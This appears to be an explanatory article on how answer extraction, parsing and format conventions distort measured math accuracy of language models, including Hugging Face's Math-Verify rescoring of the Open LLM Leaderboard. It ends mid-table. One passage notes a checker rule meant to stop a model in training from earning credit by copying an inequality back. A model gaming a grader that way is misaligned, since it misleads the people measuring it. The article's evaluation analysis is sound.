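# How answer-parsing and format failures distort the measured math accuracy of language models, and what parser feedback changes

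## How a model's answer becomes a score, and where it can be lost

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, which researchers use to measure how well a language model (a program that generates text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) does mathematics. Scoring is almost always automated. A program searches the model's text for a final answer and compares it with the benchmark's reference answer. The model's accuracy is the share of problems on which the two agree. A published accuracy therefore depends on both how often the model got the mathematics right and how often the program could read its answer. A correct answer in an unexpected form scores zero, just like a wrong one. Some benchmarks reduce this problem by sending the model a message about what went wrong and letting it answer again, but the second attempt may change the answer itself instead of just fixing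 its presentation.

Two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH, come up constantly in this field. GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K, is the easier one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 word problems written by people, each taking two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. The test set has 1,319 problems, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It contains 12,500 problems from high school competitions, in seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus, with 5,000 set aside for testing.

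### One problem, from prompt to score

A short problem from MATH illustrates the whole process. A particle is at the point (3 sin(t/4), 3 cos(t/4)) at time t; what is its speed? The answer is 3/4. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) prints this example next to a solution by Minerva, the Google model it presents.

The prompt contains the problem and usually an instruction about format. A typical instruction, from the evaluation tool EvalScope, is to "reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}". In LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, the `\boxed` command draws a frame around a formula. The scoring program uses the command to locate the final answer.

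Then the model writes its solution. Minerva differentiated the position to get the velocity and took the length of that vector. The reference solution instead divides the distance around a circle of radius 3, which is 6π, by the 8π units of time the particle takes to go around once. The choice of method doesn't affect the score, because Lewkowycz and colleagues counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer matched, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

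Suppose the model's response ends with `\boxed{\frac{3}{4}}`. The extractor, the part of the scoring program that finds the final answer, locates the box and copies its contents. Because the answer contains braces of its own, the extractor has to count braces to find the one that closes the box. If it stopped at the first closing brace, it would return `\frac{3`. Correct extraction returns `\frac{3}{4}`, which is still a string rather than a number.

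The parser turns that string, usually after some cleaning, into a mathematical object, here the rational number 3/4. The cleaning routine of Lewkowycz and colleagues deletes dollar signs and words such as "units", keeps only what follows the last equals sign, and expands the shorthand `\frac34` into the full command. They wrote these rules after looking through the reference answers and samples from two models, Minerva and OpenAI's davinci-002, so the rules fit the output of those two models best.

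Next, the checker decides whether the parsed answer equals the reference answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues used SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, to subtract one expression from the other, simplify the result, and check whether it is zero. They counted an answer as wrong if simplification took longer than five seconds. This kind of checker can accept 0.75 or 6/8 for 3/4, and √3/3 for 1/√3. On the same model outputs, switching from exact matching of the cleaned strings to this checker raised the MATH accuracy of the middle-sized Minerva by 1.1 points, from 26.5% to 27.6%, and that of davinci-002 by 0.4 points, from 18.7% to 19.1%.

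Symbolic algebra also misses correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that SymPy failed to match −4ni with −4in, where one version had the imaginary unit in upright type. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) treats extraction, parsing and comparison as separate steps and lists failures at each. Hugging Face's older checker rejected 0.333333 for 1/3, which is arguable since the two numbers differ, and "k = 1" for 1, which is hard to defend. Some researchers have given up on symbolic comparison altogether. For *The Format Tax* (2026), a study of how much accuracy models lose to output formats, the team first added SymPy to its scoring of MATH problems. SymPy still missed correct answers in unfamiliar markup, so the team switched to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference.

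Finally, the program records a 1 or 0 for each problem and averages these scores. Each problem in the GSM8K test set accounts for about 0.08 percentage points, so losing thirteen correct answers lowers a model's score by about one point.

### Six responses to the same problem

A model can fail the speed problem in several ways, only some of them mathematical. The scoring program in the table below is designed to read the answer from a LaTeX box.

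| Outcome | Meaning | How the response ends |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and readable | The program reads the answer and it equals the reference | `The speed is \boxed{\frac{3}{4}}.` |
| Unparseable answer | An answer is present, but the parser cannot turn it into a mathematical object | `The speed is \boxed{(3/4}.` |
| Missing answer | The response gives no final answer | "The speed is the length of the velocity vector, which is the square root of" |
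| Format violation | The answer breaks the stated rules of presentation, whether or not a reader could understand it | "The speed is 3/4." |
| Premise rejection | The response denies that the problem has a solution, though it has one | "The particle keeps changing direction, so it has no definite speed and the problem has no solution." |
| Wrong answer | The program reads the answer correctly and it is mathematically incorrect | `The speed is \boxed{3}.` |

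The unparseable response has an opening bracket that never closes. The response with the missing answer reached the token limit, the maximum length the evaluator allows (a token is a word or a piece of one). Lewkowycz and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per response, but models that work through a problem at length can need far more. The wrong answer omits the factor of 1/4 that the chain rule gives when differentiating sin(t/4).

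Five of the six responses score zero, but two of those five contain the correct value. A teacher would give full marks for "The speed is 3/4." and probably for the response with the unclosed bracket. These two are missed correct answers, or false negatives. The reverse error is a false acceptance, where the program scores a wrong answer as correct.

The categories overlap, format violation with nearly all the others. The unclosed bracket is both a format violation and an unparseable answer. "The speed is 3." breaks the format and is also wrong. A violation doesn't always affect the score. If the instructions ask for `\frac` and the model writes `\boxed{3/4}`, most parsers will still read it. A premise rejection is mathematically a wrong answer, but it may not be recorded as one. If the model puts "no solution" in the box, a parser that expects a number will report a parsing failure. If the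 model leaves out the box, the extractor will report that it found nothing.

The score depends on where the extractor looks as well as on what the model wrote. If the missing bracket had been the box's own, as in `\boxed{\frac{3}{4}`, the extractor would never find the end of the answer. The program would then record either "no answer" or "unparseable", depending on how its programmer wrote the search. An extractor may also fall back on the last number in the text when it finds no box. This rule recovers many answers written in sentences without a box, but it can also pick up a number from the middle of an unfinished calculation, and that number will occasionally be correct by chance. For the speed problem, a version of the rule that recognises only whole numbers would return 4.

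Researchers have not settled on common labels either. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that asks for mathematical objects such as matrices and sequences, classifies failures as unparseable, no solution, reject, format or incorrect. A response without a box counts as "no solution", as does one in which the model got stuck. In their experiment on reasoning length, Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, call a MATH response without a valid box "unparseable". *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) uses "format error" for correct reasoning with a badly presented answer. A correct response that ends with "The speed is 3/4." and has no box could thus get three different labels. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) also has a separate category for responses that break off, "truncated generation", which covers 56 of 1,068 failed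 first attempts, while other schemes group such responses with everything else that lacks an answer. Counts of "unparseable" answers from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing what each team put in the category.

### Where the three answer conventions come from

The box is the oldest of the three conventions in common use. Every solution in MATH has its final answer in a `\boxed` command. Hendrycks and colleagues made those answers follow strict rules so that each correct answer would have one particular form, which a program could check by comparing text: probabilities appear as simplified fractions, polynomials run from the highest power down, and products have no multiplication sign. They allowed a few variations, such as 0.5 for 1/2, a missing unit, or factors in a different order. The models they tested had examples of the box to copy, either from training on solutions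 in this style or from a few included in the prompt.

GSM8K, released later in 2021, marks the final answer more simply, with four hash signs. In one of its problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The reference solution works out 24 for May and 72 in total in ordinary sentences, then ends with the line `#### 72`. Four hash signs hardly ever occur in a word problem, so a program can cut the text there and keep the number.

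The third convention is to state the answer in a fixed sentence. Lewkowycz and colleagues had not trained Minerva specifically on MATH problems, so they showed it the format through four solved problems in the prompt. Each solution ended with "The final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct." The extractor searched the output for that pattern. The solutions in the prompt also boxed their answers, so a model that followed the format exactly would give its answer twice, and the extractor would read only the second copy.

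These conventions suited models that continue a text in the style of the examples before them. Later models, trained to hold conversations, end their solutions in their own ways, and evaluators have switched freely between conventions. EvalScope prompts models to box their answers to GSM8K problems, although the dataset itself uses hash signs. Oumi, a library for training language models, has a strict GSM8K extractor that accepts only a number after the hash signs, which, according to a comment in its code, "also tests the formatting of the model". Whoever writes the scorer chooses the convention, so the same problems can be used with any of the three.

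### What lost answers do to a score

A little algebra shows how much damage this can do. Let c be the share of responses whose final answer is truly correct, m the share of those correct responses that the scorer misses, and f the share of the incorrect responses that it accepts. The measured accuracy A is then

$$A = c(1 - m) + (1 - c)f.$$

The first term counts correct answers that the scorer marks correct, and the second counts wrong answers that it marks correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation for LLM judges, in different notation. The relation is much older than language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) cites Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

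In a hypothetical example, a scorer that never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0) grades two models. The first model solves 80% of the problems but often doesn't follow the answer format, so the scorer misses 20% of its correct answers. The second solves 70% and nearly always puts its answer in the box, so the scorer misses only 2% of its correct answers.

$$A_1 = 0.80 \times 0.80 = 0.64 \qquad A_2 = 0.70 \times 0.98 = 0.686$$

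The scores are 64% and 68.6%, so the model that is ten points better at mathematics scores 4.6 points lower. With the second model's figures fixed, the order flips once the scorer misses more than about 14% of the first model's correct answers.

If the scorer had missed 20% of both models' correct answers, the scores would have been 64% and 56%. Both are too low, and the gap has shrunk from ten points to eight, but the order is right. The ranking is at greater risk when the miss rate differs between models. The error in each score also depends on how good the model is, because the loss from missed answers is c times m. At m = 0.20, a model that solves 7% of the problems loses 1.4 points and one that solves 90% loses 18. An imperfect scorer can therefore lower MATH scores by many more points now that models solve most of the problems than it could when the models in the first MATH paper scored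 between 3.0% and 6.9%.

False acceptances instead raise the measured accuracy by (1 − c)f, which is largest for weak models. The two errors cancel exactly when c = f/(f + m). In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with m = 0.1 and f = 0.3 overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that. One can also calculate true accuracy from the measured score, using c = (A − f)/(1 − m − f), provided that 1 − m − f is positive and someone has read a sample of responses by hand to estimate m and f.

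Miss rates seem to differ a lot between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the share of responses that a pattern-matching extractor could not read on several multiple-choice tests. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the share was 21.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, 4.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, and 1.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-3. Some of the unread answers were surely wrong, so these figures are not m itself, but with gaps this large, m could vary widely too.

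Qian and He provide something closer to m for mathematics. They told three models to end their GSM8K solutions with the hash signs and a number, sampled 64 responses to each of the 1,319 test problems, and used an extractor that tried four patterns in order. Its records show how each model ended its responses:

| Model | Hash signs | Box | "The answer is" | Last number in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
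| Tülu-3-8B-RLVR | 99.9% | under 0.1% | none | under 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84.9% | 14.7% | none | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | under 0.1% | 22.0% | 76.3% |

With all four patterns in use, Qwen scored 90.6%, Tülu 86.1% and Llama 78.0%. Qian and He's accuracy figures for each column imply that an extractor limited to the hash signs would have scored the same responses at about 86% for Tülu, 77% for Qwen and 1% for Llama. Qwen would have dropped from first place to second because it put about one answer in seven in a box. The four-pattern scores are not the true accuracies either, because taking the last number in a text is a guess that can mark right answers wrong and wrong answers right. The extractor used that guess for three in four of Llama's responses.

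## The Open LLM Leaderboard: 3,751 models scored again with a new parser

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable language models. In February 2025 it changed three lines of code to replace the program that scored the leaderboard's math test, then evaluated all 3,751 submitted models again. Scores on the test rose by 4.66 points on average, and Hugging Face found that many models gained 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

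Hugging Face started the leaderboard in 2023, after its own researchers found it nearly impossible to reproduce the scores that other developers published. It put the same questions to every model in the same order. More than two million people visited in ten months, according to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the June 2024 announcement of a second version. That version averaged scores from six benchmarks, including a math benchmark of 1,324 problems from Level 5, the hardest of the five difficulty levels in the MATH dataset.

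In a typical problem, the task is to find 11 # 5, where # is a made-up operation with three rules. Combining a number with 0 leaves it unchanged, the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, and adding 1 to the first number increases the result by the second number plus 1. Since 0 # 5 is 5 and each of the eleven steps from 0 to 11 adds 6, the answer is 5 + 66 = 71.

Each prompt began with worked examples, five according to Hugging Face's February post but four according to its *Leaderboards documentation* and the log that a user printed in a forum post, *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*. The examples followed the template from the Minerva paper, so a model was supposed to finish with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct." The extractor looked for that sentence, SymPy converted the answer into symbolic form, and the checker compared the result with the reference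 answer.

### Where the answers went missing

Correct answers disappeared at all three steps. These examples come from Hugging Face's February post:

| Step | What the model wrote | Old scorer | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | `Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars` | found nothing | 5 |
| Extraction | a closing sentence giving the perimeter as `$14 + 7\sqrt{2}$` inches | found nothing | 14 + 7√2 |
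| Parsing | `$2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$` | 0 | the whole equation |
| Parsing | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | found nothing | a union of two intervals |
| Parsing | 100% | found nothing | 1 |
| Comparison | 0.333333, for 1/3 | different | equal |
| Comparison | {1} ∪ {1, 4}, for {1, 4} | different | equal |
| Comparison | k = 1, for 1 | different | equal |

The extraction failures happened because the model didn't end its solution with the closing sentence used in the examples. Copying that sentence could prevent these failures, but not the other two kinds. In the third row, the model copied the sentence exactly and gave the equation of a plane as its answer, but the old scorer still reduced the equation to 0.

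Minerva's cleaning routine keeps only what follows the last equals sign, which would produce that zero. If the leaderboard cleaned its reference answers the same way, any equation ending in "= 0" would have matched any other, causing false acceptances. The routine should also have turned "k = 1" into 1, so it is odd that this pair is among the failures. Hugging Face may have tested the comparison step there without the cleaning.

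The old parser could not read a two-by-two matrix of fractions, and the old checker could not recognise equal matrices as equal.

### How Math-Verify reads an answer

The replacement, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, is an open-source Python library. It keeps the three steps and makes each of them more tolerant.

Its extractor tries a list of text patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the extractor tries the last match first, which makes sense because solutions usually end with their answers. It returns the first match that the parser can convert into a SymPy object. In "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars", the pattern for boxes matches and 5 converts, so the search stops. By default the extractor accepts both LaTeX and plain expressions such as 1/2, but LaTeX must be between dollar signs, in a box or in another recognised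 environment.

If the parser can't convert the model's actual answer, the program keeps searching and may extract an expression from the middle of the solution. Evaluators can set it to stop at the first match instead. Hugging Face also recommends asking models to box their answers and giving boxed answers first priority, so the permissive extractor still works best with a fixed format.

The parser first cleans the string. It removes units ("10 cm" becomes 10), repairs common errors such as a fraction command without braces, converts 10% to 0.1, and reduces "x = 1" to 1. It then applies a formal grammar of LaTeX mathematics to build the SymPy object. The grammar covers intervals, sets and matrices, which the old parser could not handle.

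The checker runs the comparisons that need the least computation first. It compares the cleaned strings, then the structure of the expressions, which is enough to match a + b with b + a. For numbers, it checks whether the two values agree to a set precision, and it can also apply the subtraction test that Minerva's checker used. It compares matrices entry by entry and intervals by their endpoints, and it treats a < 2 and 2 > a as the same statement.

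The checker accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but it rejects the inequality when the reference answer is the interval. This is deliberate, because otherwise a model asked to solve an inequality could copy the inequality back and get the point, and a model in training might learn to do so. As a result, some correct answers written as inequalities score zero unless the evaluator changes the setting.

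Hugging Face compared three scorers on MATH. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, the software from the research group EleutherAI that the leaderboard ran on, gave a score of 8.02%. Qwen's evaluator gave 12.88% and Math-Verify 13.28%. Accepting wrong answers also raises a score, so a higher score doesn't prove that a scorer is better, and Math-Verify has faults of its own. But switching from the Harness to Qwen's evaluator, which was already in use, would have produced most of the increase that Math-Verify did.

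### Which models gained

The average gain of 4.66 points corresponds to about 61 more problems marked correct per model. Hugging Face found the largest gains in Algebra (8.27 points) and Prealgebra (6.93 points). The log in *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores* lists 307 algebra problems and 193 prealgebra problems, so these gains come to about 25 and 13 problems. The two subjects make up 38% of the test but produced over 60% of the improvement. A few models gained nearly 90 points on these subsets, so the old scorer must have accepted at most about one in ten of their answers there.

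Hugging Face attributes the concentration to answers that are sets and matrices, which are common in these subjects. It probably also arises because models solve more of the algebra problems, so a faulty scorer has more correct answers to miss there. In the same user's log, a small model from Nvidia's AceMath series scored 54% on Algebra and 50% on Prealgebra, but between 10% and 30% on the other five subsets. Even if the scorer had missed the same fraction of correct answers in every subset, the model would have lost the most points in Algebra and Prealgebra.

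The effect of rescoring varied widely across model families. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. If the new scores are about right and the old scorer rarely accepted a wrong answer, the old scorer had missed more than half of Qwen's correct answers and nearly two thirds of DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek models typically put their answers in a box, which the old extractor couldn't read. NVIDIA's *Math (natural language)*, a guide to running such tests, warns that most language models learn in training to box mathematical answers and that many may ignore a prompt that asks for something else. A model could therefore lose most of its score because its developers had trained it to end answers in a format the extractor didn't recognize.

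With Math-Verify, AceMath models dominated the top 20 in mathematics, and nearly all the models ranked right below them were Qwen derivatives. The overall ranking also changed, although the top four stayed the same. Mathematics was one sixth of the overall average, so a model that gained 30 points in mathematics gained five overall.

### Should the models have followed the examples?

Users had suspected the scorer for months. In July 2024, invalid-access (2024) pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM* that Meta's large Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct model had scored 2.72%, or 36 of 1,324 problems. Another user, huu-ontocord, asked in *phi-3-small-128k MATH Lvl 5 is 0* whether formatting explained the zero score of a Microsoft model that had ranked ninth overall when the leaderboard's second version launched. A staff member reran the evaluation, got the same score, and suggested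 that the test was simply hard for this model. The rerun couldn't rule out a formatting problem, because the same scorer would fail to parse the same answers again.

The maintainers gave a fuller defence that September, after SandInTheDunes asked about a large gap between two versions of a Qwen model in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. They agreed that the model gave good answers in the wrong format, but wanted to penalise this because they expected "quality models" to follow the format of the examples. They argued that people often show a model a sample of formatted data and need the same format back, and that the penalty also revealed which models had become so tied to one format that they were useless for some tasks.

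Every model saw the same examples, and examples can teach a format. The leaderboard's documentation calls for showing them to models trained to follow instructions in conversation as earlier turns of the conversation, so such a model would appear to have used the closing sentence several times already. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested recent models on GSM8K with a scorer that took the last number in the response, although the prompt asked for the answer in a box. Adding eight worked examples raised the scores. Some of the gain remained when they replaced the questions and solutions in the examples with "xxx" and kept only the phrase "So the answer is". When they replaced that phrase too, scores fell back to the level without examples. Once they corrected the extractor to read boxes, the prompt without examples did best, so the examples had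 mostly been teaching models how to end a response.

The same experiments show that examples have little effect on strong models. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" hardly changed accuracy. But Cheng and colleagues always included an instruction to use a box, which competed with the examples. Their results therefore make it plausible, but don't prove, that Qwen2.5 models did not follow the leaderboard's examples.

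Even if every model could have copied the format, this defence applies only to extraction failures. It doesn't apply to the plane equation, because the model that wrote it used the required sentence exactly. The defence is also weaker for boxed answers if the leaderboard used Minerva's solved problems unchanged. The answer in each was also boxed, so a model that stopped after the box would have copied one of the two forms it was shown.

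The penalty was also a poor measure of the skill the maintainers wanted to reward, because models that solved more problems lost more points for the same formatting fault. Readers of the leaderboard also couldn't distinguish this fault from weak mathematics. A model could score 10% by solving 10% of the problems and formatting every answer correctly, or by solving 50% and formatting only a fifth of its correct answers correctly. The leaderboard already had a separate test of formatting, IFEval, which checks whether models obey explicit instructions such as "use format y". Obeying an instruction isn't quite the same skill as imitating an example, but readers can at least tell what an IFEval score measures.

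In the June 2024 announcement, Hugging Face's staff noted that chat versions of models sometimes scored considerably lower on MATH than the originals, and inferred that some chat training can impair mathematical ability, apparently by making models too wordy. By September, the maintainers were attributing such models' low scores to their failure to copy the template. They had seen a similar problem in the first version of the leaderboard, which cut off GSM8K responses at a colon. This unfairly lowered the scores of wordy models and left several, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, with zero.

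The maintainers could reasonably penalise models for ignoring examples, but they had no good reason to record the penalty as a mathematics score. Hugging Face largely agreed in February 2025, when it called the lost answers an issue for anyone who wants to know "how good the model is at math".

### After the leaderboard

On 14 March 2025, four weeks after the corrected scores came out, Hugging Face staff member burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and pointed readers to rankings that other groups maintain. Hugging Face now lists it as an archived project, with more than 11,000 models evaluated since 2023.

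Worked examples were going out of use at about the same time. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, everyone was testing models without them by early 2025, and they are now very rare in tests of instruction-trained models. Evaluators state the required format in the prompt instead. This removes the ambiguity of the Minerva examples, but models still revert to their usual answer formats. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3 models for a line beginning "Answer:" and got scores 20 to more than 40 points below the published ones on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH.

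A follow-up, *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), separates the effects of extraction and comparison, which Hugging Face had illustrated but not quantified. It applies three scorers to the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, eight for each MATH-500 problem. A scorer that looked only for the "Answer:" line gave 18.55%. Also accepting a boxed answer when that line was missing raised the score to 78.15%, and Math-Verify raised it to 96.35%. The follow-up attributes the last 18 points to symbolic comparison, which can match 0.5 with 1/2 or 2√2 with √8, but some of them may belong to extraction because Math-Verify also uses its own extractor. Results on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, support the follow-up's explanation. Every answer there is a whole number, so symbolic comparison has almost no differences in notation to resolve. Accepting boxed answers raised the score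 from 5.0% to 73.3%, and Math-Verify added only 2.5 points.

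## Grade-school word problems: automatic extraction compared with human reading

GSM8K's reference answers are also whole numbers, apart from a few that are probably mistakes, so most of the difficulty in scoring is finding the right number in the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the effect of this step by applying three extractors to the same Qwen3-8B responses to the test problems. Accuracy is 90.37% when the extractor takes the last number in each response, 87.87% when it accepts only a number after the four hash signs, and 54.59% when it searches more loosely for phrases and equals signs. The looser search presumably scores lowest because worked arithmetic contains many equals signs that don't introduce the final answer.

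### The last number in the text

The last-number rule suits word problems because most solutions end with the answer. But because it finds a number in almost every response, its extraction errors look like wrong answers from the model rather than missing answers.

Taking the last number in a response as the answer fails when a model adds another number after the answer. In one problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and must sell them at $44 each to make $24. If a model ends with "The price should be $44 for Lee to make $24", the rule returns 24 and the response is marked wrong. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) found that extra information at the end of a sentence was the most frequent cause of missed correct answers. The paper's scorer also rejected some correctly extracted answers because it compared strings,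 so "24.0" didn't match a reference answer of 24. A numerical comparison like the one in Math-Verify would avoid that error.

The opposite error is to credit a number the model didn't give as its answer. In *MathCAMPS*, a set of computer-generated school problems, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) describe a problem whose answer is 2. The response "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls" implies an answer of 9, but their rule-based extractor returns 2 and marks the response correct. The last-number rule would return 9 here, but it would make the same mistake on "Sally bought 9 dolls on day 2".

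Mishra and colleagues saw only a handful of such false acceptances across 23 models. Missed correct answers were a bigger problem, so the researchers used the language model Llama-3 70B to extract the answer again from every response the extractor had marked wrong. This greatly reduced the number of missed answers for a few models, especially DeepSeek's. Because they didn't recheck the responses already marked correct, this second pass could raise scores but not lower them.

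### Strict and flexible scores

EleutherAI's Harness gives two GSM8K scores for the same responses. The strict score accepts an answer only if it follows the marker used in the worked examples, which is "####" in the standard version of the task and "The answer is" in another. The flexible score takes the last number in the response as the answer.

The strict rule resembles GSM8K's official scoring function. *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026) explains that this function looks for the first set of hash signs followed by one space and a number, so "Answer: 6" and `#### $6` both fail.

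The flexible score is often higher, but not always. In *zip2zip++* (2026), a study of ways to make models process text in fewer tokens, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scores 37% under the strict rule and 75% under the flexible one. A 14-billion-parameter model in the same study scores 66% under the strict rule but 49% under the flexible one, because the last-number rule fails on the form of 275 of its 1,319 responses. Combining the two rules gives that model 70%.

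Both rules can fail in a single comparison. *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on speeding up models by skipping some of their layers, compares a modified model with the original. The strict rule extracts no answer from 271 (20.5%) of the original model's responses because the marker is missing or something other than a number follows it, as in `#### $21`. The modified model uses the marker properly but then adds its confidence. When it writes "Confidence: 95%" after `#### 594`, the flexible rule returns 95.

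Under the strict rule, the modified model therefore scores 5.31 points higher than the original, but under the flexible rule it scores 5.53 points lower. *vSkipper* settles on using the strict rule wherever that rule finds an answer and taking the last number everywhere else, which puts the modified model 3.26 points behind. Trying the strict rule first makes sense, because a number after an explicit marker is much better evidence of the intended answer than one that merely comes last.

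The choice of rule also matters more when the competing methods score close together. *QAM* (2026) compares two methods of merging saved versions of a model. In one set of tests, the strict rule lowers one method's score by 4.6 to 6.4 points and the other's by less than one, but the better method leads by at least 30 points under either rule. The differences are much smaller in *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026), which tests ways of compressing the intermediate results that a model stores while it writes. Under the flexible rule, the variants differ by only two correct answers, 816 against 818. The strict rule cannot extract an answer from 227 to 266 responses, depending on the variant, while the flexible rule fails on at most one. That variation of up to 39 responses could easily make nearly equal variants look different.

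The labels don't mean the same thing everywhere. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), from the company Liquid AI, calls a score "strict" if the extracted answer must equal the reference exactly and "loose" if a substring match is enough. The company used the loose score for GSM8K because Google's Gemma 3 models did badly under the strict one. However, a substring test, taken literally, could accept 16 when the answer is 6.

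### What human readers found in 2024

Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, compared automatic extraction with human reading as part of a study of overfitting on GSM8K. GSM8K is public, so its test problems may have leaked into models' training data. A model that has partly memorised them will score higher on GSM8K than on new problems of equal difficulty. To measure this form of overfitting, the team paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K.

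The GSM1k study scored models on both GSM8K and GSM1k with a modified version of the Harness, which took the last number in each response as the answer and required an exact string match. It also raised the response limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens because some models were being cut off. Several model families, notably Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models, did consistently better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, with gaps of up to 8 points for individual models. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

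People then extracted the answers of 11 models by hand. The table shows six of these models. The gap is the GSM8K score minus the GSM1k score, calculated before rounding.

| Model | GSM1k, automatic | GSM1k, human | GSM8K, automatic | GSM8K, human | Gap, automatic | Gap, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.5% | 95.2% | 80.2% | 95.5% | −2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.4% | 93.3% | 71.9% | 92.6% | −2.4 | −0.6 |
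| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8% | 95.1% | 89.8% | 95.2% | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 89.5% | 90.1% | 89.6% | 91.7% | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 87.5% | 85.3% | 89.2% | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 36.6% | 37.5% | 41.5% | 42.2% | 4.9 | 4.7 |

Human reading raised every score, but by very different amounts. Mistral Large gained about 2 points on GSM1k and 4 on GSM8K, while Claude 3 Opus gained about 13 and 15. On GSM1k, Opus moved from eighth of the 11 models to first, and Claude 3 Sonnet from tenth to fourth. Anyone choosing a model for arithmetic by the automatic scores would have ranked Opus below Mistral Large, although Opus scored nearly 8 points higher under human reading.

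The conclusion about overfitting survived because it rests on differences between two scores of the same model. If the scorer never accepts a wrong answer and misses the same share m of a model's correct answers on both sets, the measured gap is

$$c_8(1-m) - c_1(1-m) = (1-m)(c_8 - c_1),$$

where c₈ and c₁ are the true accuracies on GSM8K and GSM1k. Missed answers can therefore shrink a gap but can't create or reverse one. In practice the miss rates were close without being identical. Taking the human readings as the truth, the scorer missed 16.0% of Opus's correct answers on GSM8K and 13.3% on GSM1k. Across the 11 models, scores rose by as much as 21 points, but no gap changed by more than 2.6.

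This check covers few of the models that the study called overfit. Zhang and colleagues wanted to build a leaderboard of the best models, so they chose the 11 models for human reading mainly because they did well on GSM1k. Only CodeLlama had a large gap among the 11, and human reading barely changed that gap. The models with the largest gaps, such as Yi-6B-Chat at 8.0 points, were not included.

The argument also weakens as the miss rate rises, and it fails badly for DeepSeek's deepseek-math-7b-rl. With the standard prompt, this model scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k, so it appeared to do better on the new problems. With another prompt, which used different worked examples that each ended in "The answer is", it scored 76.0% and 69.6%. This 6.4-point gap was the second largest under that prompt.

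The standard prompt probably led the model to write answers that the scorer couldn't parse, since new examples are unlikely to have quadrupled its ability at arithmetic. If the scorer missed three quarters of the model's correct answers, a true gap of 6.4 points would shrink to 1.6, and a small difference in miss rates between the two sets could then reverse it. The study's broad pattern was similar under both prompts, but the gap measured for any one model is unreliable when the scorer misses many of its correct answers.

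### Changing the prompt and the parser separately

The DeepSeek case leaves it unclear how much the new prompt changed the mathematics and how much only the format. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAER*, separated these effects for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. They were trying, without success, to improve it by training it on its own saved solutions. They had decided not to trust any run in which their parser read fewer than 90% of the answers.

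Their early runs failed that test. The parser, which also extracted the answers, required a rigid format on the last line and could not read 26 of the responses in a pilot. Only one of those had hit the token limit. The other 25 ended normally but gave answers such as `\boxed{#### 39}`, which combines two conventions, or the placeholder `<number>` itself.

The team then made two changes at once. They added an instruction to the prompt to end with the hash signs and a number, and they wrote a more tolerant parser that takes the last number after the final hash signs, or the last number in the response if there are none. Every answer became readable, but nobody could tell which change deserved the credit. So they tested all four combinations on 64 other problems, and later on 512 new ones:

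| Prompt | Parser | Readable, 64 problems | Correct, 64 problems | Readable, 512 problems | Correct, 512 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 87.5% | 73.4% | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| Original | Tolerant | 100% | 82.8% | 100% | 85.7% |
| With format instruction | Original | 98.4% | 76.6% | 98.6% | 84.6% |
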